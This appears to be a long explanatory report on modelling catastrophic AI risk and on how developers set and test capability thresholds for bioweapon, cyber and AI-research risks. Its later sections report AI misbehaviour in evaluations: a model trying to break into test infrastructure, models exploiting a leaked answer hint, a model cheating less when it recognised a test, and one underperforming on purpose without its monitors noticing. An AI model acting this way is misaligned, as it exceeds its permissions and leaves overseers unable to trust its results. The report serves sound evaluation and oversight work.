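*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and the links between them. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map runs from the ways people might build highly capable AI, through the possible speed of progress and the effect of safety research, to several kinds of failure. In the software version, users can add probabilities and see how changing one estimate affects the others. This helps researchers find the source of a disagreement. For example, two researchers who differ about the chance of a takeover may find that they do so because they disagree about whether AI systems will redesign themselves.

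An arrow in this map means that learning about one question should change a person's estimate for another. Some of the arrows also represent causes, but others don't, so the map can't always show what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose that companies which publish detailed safety reports have fewer accidents, simply because careful companies do both. The reports are good evidence about a company's safety, but a regulator who forced a careless company to publish one would not prevent any accidents. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematics for this difference, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, count among the foundations of AI risk modelling. In Pearl's notation:

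P(accident | report) ≠ P(accident | do(report))

The left side is the chance of an accident at a company that has published a report, and the right side is the chance of an accident if somebody makes the company publish a report.

The project's map also contains no loops, and Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks can't represent feedback directly either. An analyst can represent it indirectly by drawing a separate copy of each node for each year, so that competition in 2027 leads to shortcuts in 2028, which increase competition in 2029. But the network then requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes requires a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations.

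An explanatory model should specify what an intervention would change and what observation would count against the model. The analysis of the DNA company does both. It predicts that no flagged order will ship unread if managers abolish the two-day rule, and it is wrong if the company's records show that the officer has read every flagged order since the upgrade.

The theory of gradual disempowerment is clearer about what its remedies would protect than about what evidence would count against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, such as taxing AI revenue to support human work, and say which influence each should protect. They also propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, among other things. To turn these measures into a test, they would have to name a result that would count against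 the theory. One candidate is finding that a group of countries drew most of their revenue from AI companies for ten years and remained as responsive to voters as before.

Arguments about sudden extinction are harder still to test. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) warns that gathering even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if it is real. The paper therefore turns to theoretical models and lists five conditions a model must meet to inform arguments about extinction from a misaligned agent. In general, a model can't count against an argument if it leaves out what the argument depends on. For example, a simulation in which an AI system has no way to influence its overseers provides no evidence about whether a real system would manipulate them.

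### The price of leaving interactions out

Critics of models with many feedbacks complain that they can fit any outcome. If people lose their influence, the modeller concludes that the reinforcing loops were strong, and if they keep it, that the balancing loops were stronger. System dynamics, the field that simulates such loops on computers, has long faced similar complaints. Featherston and Doolan mention objections to the size and complexity of particular models in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*. The problem is serious because raising g in the feedback formula from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final change, from ten times the initial one to twenty, and no expert could reliably tell those two values apart. Jedlička wants to add more social mechanisms to widen the range of plausible futures, but a wider range makes it harder for any observation to contradict the model.

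Defenders of these models reply that leaving out an interaction is also a strong assumption. An analyst who draws no arrow from competition to monitoring assumes that competition has no effect on monitoring, which hardly anyone believes. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. According to Jackson and colleagues, the omission can make an estimate too low or too high. For instance, it would be too high if a first disaster alarmed governments so much that they prevented a second. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, argues on practical grounds for including feedback and delays, because people who ignore them often cause the problems they are trying to solve.

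The DNA company could make this mistake. Once managers abolish the two-day rule, the backlog grows by ten orders a day without limit, customers complain, and the managers are tempted to bring the rule back. An analyst who left out this loop would recommend only abolishing the rule, a remedy that might last just a few weeks. The loop is worth including because it leads the analyst to recommend hiring a second officer as well, and because the company can soon check whether complaints rise as predicted.

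The defenders are right that the strength of an interaction is usually not zero, but this doesn't help anyone estimate it. A sensible compromise is to start with a simple pathway, add an interaction only if it could change a decision, and write down its expected strength before the evidence arrives. This is feasible for a company's review queue or its monitoring of coding agents, where evidence arrives within weeks. The strength of the loops in gradual disempowerment may not be clear for decades, so for now models of them are more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

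## Can a threat model be worded precisely enough to test?

Writing down a prediction before seeing the evidence helps only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Evaluators can test only proxies for a catastrophe, so they identify a capability from the threat model, then choose an indicator of that capability, a test of the indicator and a cut-off score. Each step makes the claim easier to check but less closely connected to the catastrophe.

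### From a threat model to a cut-off

In one threat model, people with basic technical training use an AI model to make a known biological or chemical weapon and kill thousands. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to such novices, but doesn't define how much assistance is meaningful. The threshold also covers only part of the threat model, since attackers would still have to avoid the police and release the weapon. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators for both kinds of weapon because biological weapons could do more harm. As a result, a model that was dangerous only in chemistry might go unnoticed.

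The indicator comes from a hypothesis in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that helps a scientist work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model has this knowledge. But the threshold concerns what a novice can achieve with the model's help. A novice might not know what to ask, or might be unable to carry out even excellent advice.

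One of the four tests for the High threshold has 322 virology questions. Each describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, from which the model must pick exactly the true ones. Real laboratory problems don't come with a list of possible answers. The cut-off is 31 per cent, the estimated score of a virologist at the 80th percentile of a group of 36. This figure is precise but only loosely connected to the threat. A model that scored 25 per cent would fall below the cut-off and still beat the average expert, who scored 22 per cent. Nobody has shown that models start to give novices meaningful help somewhere between 25 and 31 per cent.

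The cut-off also depends on which experts take the test. For another of the tests, OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, which is roughly the third-best score. A different group could have moved it by several points. For three tests of the higher "Critical" threshold, the company found it difficult to set any cut-off and relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

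OpenAI calls these cut-offs "indicative thresholds". A model that passes one may have reached the real threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. This is sensible because a test score can misrepresent the threat in many ways, but it means that the published number alone doesn't determine whether a model has reached the real threshold.

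### Reliable tests and valid tests

Specialists in educational and psychological testing distinguish between reliability and validity. A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives similar results. It is valid for a purpose if the results support the conclusion people want to draw. For example, a spelling test that ranks pupils the same way every week is reliable, but it isn't a valid test of their arithmetic.

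In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

X = T + E

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Under the theory's assumptions, the correlation between a test and whatever it should predict can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore correlate at most 0.9 with, say, novices' success in a laboratory, and it may not correlate with their success at all.

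A test's reliability is easier to improve than its validity. The 156-question test has a cut-off of 36.4 per cent, based on 12 scientists. If the questions are independent, a model whose true success rate equals the cut-off could easily score anywhere from 29 to 44 per cent. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the width of that range, but would not show whether solving laboratory problems on paper predicts success in practical laboratory work.

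ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, shows that a repeatable score can still mislead. It measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and OpenAI's model Astra got full marks. In one task, however, Astra failed to build an attack from the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. Astra would probably get full marks again, but the score partly measures its memory of published flaws. OpenAI responded by building a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

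The company also retired two biological design tests. In one, exactly one of five candidate proteins was correct. The test was supposed to hide this from the model, but some earlier versions of the model inferred it from a variable name that included "single_true". AI models scored the other test, so a high mark might only have meant that Astra had learned to make the same mistakes as the scorers.

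Refusals can push scores the other way. On one set of questions about laboratory knowledge, with a cut-off of 80 per cent, Astra scored 63 if its refusals counted as wrong and 90 if they counted as right. OpenAI counts them as right to get an upper bound, a cautious choice that here put Astra above the cut-off. A developer that announced the cut-off in advance, but not how it would count refusals, could still have chosen the result.

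### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

A threshold can be ambiguous before anyone has designed a test for it. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that automates research. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's update log (2026), this could mean that AI doubles either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. After comments from readers, the company chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April.

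Anthropic explains the arithmetic in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that power go three times as far. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

(3 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 81

The answer is 81 rather than 18 because each year's gain multiplies the gain of the year before.

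With the same figures, the two readings give very different thresholds. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and algorithms consequently improve twice as fast, they improve ninefold in a year (3 × 3). Computing power still grows only threefold, because data centres take as long to build as before. Total progress is then 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. That satisfies the productivity reading but is far below the 81-fold progress the other reading requires. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three normal years' worth, in one year. A company could therefore cross the threshold on one reading long before it did on the other. The gap may be wider still, since Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

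Version 3.1 caused another problem by replacing the 2018 to 2024 yardstick with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, which nobody can observe. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold, yet a graph would show no change in the rate. Under version 3.1, this arguably crossed the threshold. Anthropic ruled it out in version 3.4, from July, by also requiring progress to be twice the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the example, that would take two years' worth of ninefold progress in one year, or 81-fold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

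OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes a more concrete test. A model crosses the threshold if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The time is easy to measure, but it is hard to judge whether two later models differ by as much as o1 and o3. OpenAI labels this a "lagging indicator", because the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. The alternative test, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", might give earlier warning but is much vaguer.

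### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on several words that the company doesn't define. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and to do it "without human intervention". Engineers harden a system by removing weak points and adding protections, but they can always add more, so no natural line separates "reasonably hardened" from "hardened".

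OpenAI had to apply these words in September 2026, when it decided that Astra had reached Critical.

| Phrase | Strict reading | Loose reading | Published evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | Most types of critical system, including industrial controllers | Several widely used products | Expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system, plus benchmarks and outside tests on other software |
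| "hardened" | The current release with every available protection | A well-maintained product with strong protections | Success against the browser's official release; the outside tester Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| "without human intervention" | One instruction and no further contact | No human advice on how to attack | Experts supplied a goal, source code and tools but no ideas |

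The browser test shows how hard the last phrase is to apply. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, and the experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts gave no technical advice, but they did spot the problem and set a new goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the company's threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The evidence fits this paraphrase better than the original. "Well-protected" is weaker than "hardened", the systems need no longer be critical, and a person may guide some of the steps. OpenAI's decision was the cautious one, since it obliged the company to add safeguards. But the threshold's wording would also have let a company in a hurry point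 to Irregular's result and the two expert-led tests, and conclude from the same evidence that Astra was below the threshold.

A strict reading of "without human intervention" would also miss much of the danger. Attackers are short of skilled people. A model that cut an expert's work on each attack from 400 hours to 4 would still need a human, but it would let that expert attack a hundred times as many targets. Hours of expert time per successful attack would be easier to measure and would track the threat more closely. OpenAI could change the wording when it revises the framework, as it said it would in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

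### Fixed and moving baselines

Developers mostly measure uplift against a baseline from a fixed date in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as one baseline and its researchers' output in 2024 as another, for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it rewrote in May 2026, depends on whether a model can replace experts that a team with only 2023's AI models would have needed.

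A baseline that moved with each release could hide a large increase in risk. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20 per cent over the model before it. Evaluators who compare each model only with its predecessor will never find a doubling. Against a fixed baseline, the fourth model crosses the threshold, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. By the tenth model, novices are about six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

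A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. A control group would need the internet as it was in 2021, but web pages and search results now contain a great deal of AI-written text. People who have used chatbots for years have also learned things from them, and they still know those things when evaluators take the chatbot away for a trial.

A fixed baseline can also be a poor guide to what a developer should do. If a rival's equally capable model is freely available, a developer prevents less harm by restricting its own. OpenAI therefore keeps the threshold fixed and lets rivals' conduct affect only the safeguards. It may relax them if it has confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than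 the other developer. OpenAI is right to keep the threshold fixed, because a model's abilities don't change when a competitor releases something. The last condition is weak, though, because a company could keep relaxing its safeguards as its least careful rival does, as long as its own stay slightly stronger.

### Four kinds of threshold

Developers can set a threshold for a benchmark score, a capability, an outcome or an estimate of risk. The thresholds that are easiest to apply tend to be the least directly related to the harm.

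| Kind | Example | Precision | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 31 per cent on the virology questions | High | Low, because several assumptions connect the score to an attack |
| Capability | Meaningful help for novices making known weapons | Low, unless the developer defines the terms | Moderate |
| Outcome | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Fairly high, if people can agree on what happened | Often high, but the evidence may come too late |
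| Quantified risk | A yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths (invented) | High on paper, low in practice | Very high |

A limit on quantified risk is the most attractive option in principle, because it applies directly to the harm people want to avoid and, unlike a capability threshold, gives a developer credit for safeguards. But it is hard to tell whether a model is within the limit. Suppose a regulator had limited yearly ransomware damage to $500 million. From SaferAI's estimates for the AI of October 2025, one analyst could have cited the most likely figure, $103 million, and another the top of the range, $1.7 billion. The regulator would have to specify how sure a developer must be that damage is below the limit. A rule requiring 95 per cent confidence would have been clear, and that AI would have failed it.

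The four kinds work best together. A developer can decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capability would push risk above that level, and choose benchmarks that give early warning. Publishing the reasoning that connects these steps matters as much as publishing the thresholds, because it would let outsiders check whether a given score should cause concern.

### Exact and wrong, or vague and convenient

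Critics can object that exact thresholds measure the wrong thing, while vague ones let the developer, who has the most to gain from a lenient answer, decide whether they have been met. Anthropic's experience supports both objections.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified some tests in advance. A year later the company reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with better ones, and listed this among the cases in which it might have broken the letter of its rules. Another rule required a sixfold margin of further scaling between a model and the threshold, but the company could not reliably predict that margin. In version 2.0 Anthropic dropped preset tests and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified.

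The more flexible approach had its own drawback. By February 2026, Anthropic had found that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were released before the trials ended. OpenAI's framework also leaves a lot unspecified. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it contains no details of the capability tests.

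A company has a strong reason to prefer the lenient reading of an ambiguous sentence when the strict reading could force it to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy required such a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

One remedy is to publish worked cases. Judges use earlier decisions to apply phrases like "reasonable care", and a developer could use invented test results in the same way. For example, it could state whether successful attacks on six browsers and no industrial controllers would count as "many". Anthropic's explanation of why steady progress doesn't cross its research threshold is one such case. These cases take little effort to write, and they narrow the meaning of a phrase without tying the company to a test that may soon be obsolete.

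A developer can also use several indicators, so that one faulty test can't settle the question, but it then needs a rule for combining them. Suppose each of four independent tests has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If one flag is enough, a harmless model will raise a false alarm 34 per cent of the time. Requiring three flags cuts that to about 0.4 per cent, but the developer will miss dangerous models more often. Real tests are also rarely independent. All four of OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold concern laboratory troubleshooting or unwritten knowledge. If something else is holding attackers back, all four will mislead in the same direction. A trial with novices would be more informative than a fifth set of questions.

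Outside judges would reduce the conflict of interest, and Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its current policy does not go that far. It requires an outside review if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. The company's own reading of a difficult threshold therefore helps determine whether outsiders must check its work, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time.

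A developer could also test a threshold's wording by giving five outside specialists the same evidence and asking each separately whether the model has crossed the threshold. A three-to-two split would show that the wording is unreliable. Even if all five agreed, the underlying tests could still be invalid, because the specialists might share a mistaken assumption about what attackers need.

These remedies don't remove the dilemma, but they make vague wording less useful to the developer. It also helps to decide in advance whether an uncertain result will count as reaching the threshold. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability in August, it added safeguards before settling what "many" or "hardened" meant.

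### What to state in advance

Besides the actor, the pathway and the outcome, the authors of a threat model should write down, before testing begins:

- the baseline and its date;
- the meaning of each important term, with a case on either side of the line;
- the reason for thinking that the indicator tracks the capability;
- the conditions of the test, including tools, time, attempts, human help and the treatment of refusals;
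- the cut-off, its margin of error, and the rule for combining several tests;
- who decides, and what follows from an unclear result;
- the date or event after which somebody must repeat the work.

In a hypothetical specification of the Critical cyber threshold, outside specialists could choose ten critical systems of different types, each in its current release with the standard protections switched on, and keep the list secret. The model gets a one-sentence goal, the usual tools and 72 hours, with no further human contact. If it breaks into five or more systems through previously unknown flaws, it has crossed the threshold. If it breaks into one to four, the developer treats it as having crossed until further tests show otherwise. If it breaks into none, the developer rules out the capability for that version of the model and those tools. That conclusion would still be uncertain, because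 a model with a true success rate of about 26 per cent would fail all ten attempts one time in twenty. Security experts could reasonably dispute each of these numbers, and should do so before anyone knows the result.

Whoever writes a threat model should also state what would count against it. OpenAI's biological tests are based on the assumption that novices lack laboratory know-how and that a model can supply it. If models keep outscoring virologists, but novices who use them still do no better in a laboratory than novices who don't, OpenAI should drop that assumption and look for whatever else is stopping the novices.

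## What have tests of these threat models shown?

Researchers have tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices, and found that models from mid-2025 made little measurable difference. Security specialists have since confirmed that a newer model can break into well-protected software, and Anthropic has become less confident that its models cannot yet automate its research. These results mostly concern the capability at the start of each threat model, and researchers have tested the later steps far less.

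### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

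Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

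More sensitive measures favoured the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

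The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which 55% of the internet group managed anyway. If success on each task was independent, perfect help with growing cells could have raised overall success by a factor of at most 1.8 (1 / 0.55). The other two core tasks were the main obstacles for the novices, and the trial found no significant benefit on them.

Models that gave novices little help in the trial had already outperformed experts on written questions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026). One possible explanation is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer. Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of the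 AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against the idea that people just needed to use the models more.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written, coding and similar tasks related to biosecurity. Ten people without a science or engineering background did the written tasks, and 47 people with such a background did the programming. Those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Similarly, Claude raised scores about 2.5-fold in Anthropic's planning trial. Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the practical skill.

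None of these tests covered a whole attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. Their novices had eight weeks, whereas a determined group might take a year. The trial also cannot settle how much AI helps a team of trained biologists design something new. According to the METR post, that question is likely to be much harder to study, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

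Even a large uplift in the laboratory might not increase the final risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought much of the risk depends on things such a trial doesn't measure.

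### The zone of ambiguity

Quick tests of biological knowledge are most useful while models fail them, because a model that can't answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models rapidly overtaking experts in the areas tested. But the 2025 trial shows that a model can get an excellent score and still give novices little measurable help, so passing doesn't establish that the risk is high.

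Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Longer studies could resolve the ambiguity, but four new frontier models appeared during the 2025 trial, and the paper came out almost eight months after the first session, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The trial remains good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but it is not evidence that the models of December 2026 are harmless.

Anthropic has responded by applying the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. This protects against the worse possibility, but the company admits that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act. The filters also sometimes block questions from legitimate scientists.

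The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests mean, while developers keep using the quick tests for each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The plan depends on being able to tighten safeguards after a release if a later trial gives a worrying result, so it doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

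When a developer can't rule out a capability, its safety argument depends more on its safeguards, and these can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors who rate its models' answers had used them for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology, in 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, and no test of the models' knowledge of biology could have revealed that the filters were off. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

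### Breaking into software

Capability is easier to confirm in cybersecurity, because evaluators can run an attack and see whether it works. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two skills separately for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

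For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show much difference.

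The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to secure their software with its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same budget and code. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save human time.

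AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI's tests of Astra partly answered that question for a newer model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had. Between those dates, it tested the model on 20 serious browser flaws too recent for Astra to have memorised. Astra exploited them much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it broke into the browser and also gained full control of a well-protected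 operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The successful attacks are hard to dispute, though whether they amount to "many" critical systems is a question of wording. One working attack proves that a model can break into a particular product, but no number of failures rules it out, because a later attempt might succeed with better tools or more time.

OpenAI considers two pathways from this capability to severe harm. In one, criminals or hostile states use the model. For this pathway, OpenAI tested the safeguards as well as the capability. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if one attempt in twelve succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is better than even. Other filters and account bans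 would lower that chance, though attackers could raise it by practising how to write such requests.

In the other pathway, the model attacks something without permission. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure, as agents had done in the Hugging Face incident that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to break in during 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to prepare Astra and had based the test on the same incident. The result is therefore better evidence that OpenAI fixed a known problem than that Astra will behave well in situations nobody foresaw.

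### Automating AI research

Research is harder to test than hacking because it includes many kinds of work, some of which take months to judge. Anthropic's earlier AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but the decision, like the one for Opus 4.5, depended on assessments that the company considered too subjective.

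If Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic chose to do similar work in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 without settling whether the model had reached the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, but it left outsiders with little idea of how close the model was to replacing a researcher.

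Anthropic's February risk report made the broader claim that there was very little risk from models automating research in any field. METR, an outside reviewer, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR questioned the sample size and framing of the evidence, and pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers completely.

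By April, Mythos Preview was beating the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the model's system card. Such tasks can no longer show whether a model is slightly better than people or far better. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its evidence included a survey of 18 staff.

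Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the period to 15 July and rates the risk from automated research as low, again with reduced confidence. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull. This made research significantly faster, but Anthropic judged that it was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

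A new test, CoBench, gives some idea of how far the models had to go. It uses problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

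Model 2 would need two or three more gains as large as its lead over the Mythos models to reach the mark. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so a model's score on the whole range of problems would be higher. Mythos Preview still did better than the newer Mythos 5, so small differences may mean little. The test also starts from a problem that someone has already noticed, whereas a researcher has to decide which problems are worth working on.

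Anthropic regards its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, as an early warning. It most fears AI research that speeds itself up until effective scaling grows by a factor of a thousand to ten billion in one year. At the ninefold yearly rate in Anthropic's example, this would be roughly three to ten years of progress in one. CoBench can't show whether automation would lead to such acceleration, which depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it has to wait for computing power.

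The threat model also covers research outside AI, where there is even less evidence. Anthropic's estimate that AI had accelerated robotics by 10 per cent came from one interview. The people it consulted about biotechnology thought physical experiments were still the main constraint.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose that evaluators think a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous capability. An incapable model passes their test 2 per cent of the time. A capable one passes 95 per cent of the time if they draw out its abilities well, with good tools, instructions and enough attempts, but only 40 per cent of the time if they do this badly. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is capable once they know the result:

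| Result | Careful test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 98% | 95% |
| The model fails | 5% | 38% |

A pass is strong evidence in both cases, but a failure is strong evidence only if the test was good, and evaluators may not know how good it was. The figures also hold only if a pass is genuine, which it isn't if the model has memorised the answers.

Evaluators can underestimate a model by testing an unfinished version, as happened with Mythos Preview. Laboratory trials can also underestimate a model because the results depend partly on how skilled participants are at using it. The METR post predicts that users will get better at getting help from models and that outside developers will build more useful tools, though both could take months.

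A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, and then gave it programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour there. The experiment shows that a model can get a clean result on a test and still cheat elsewhere, but it doesn't show how common this is, because Anthropic deliberately made the model misaligned.

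Deliberate underperformance is worse, because it can hide a capability as well as a tendency. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. Astra did this when evaluators pushed it to evade the monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests, it respected restrictions more than its predecessor did. Still, to rule out a capability in such a model, a developer needs some reason to believe that the model is trying on the tests.

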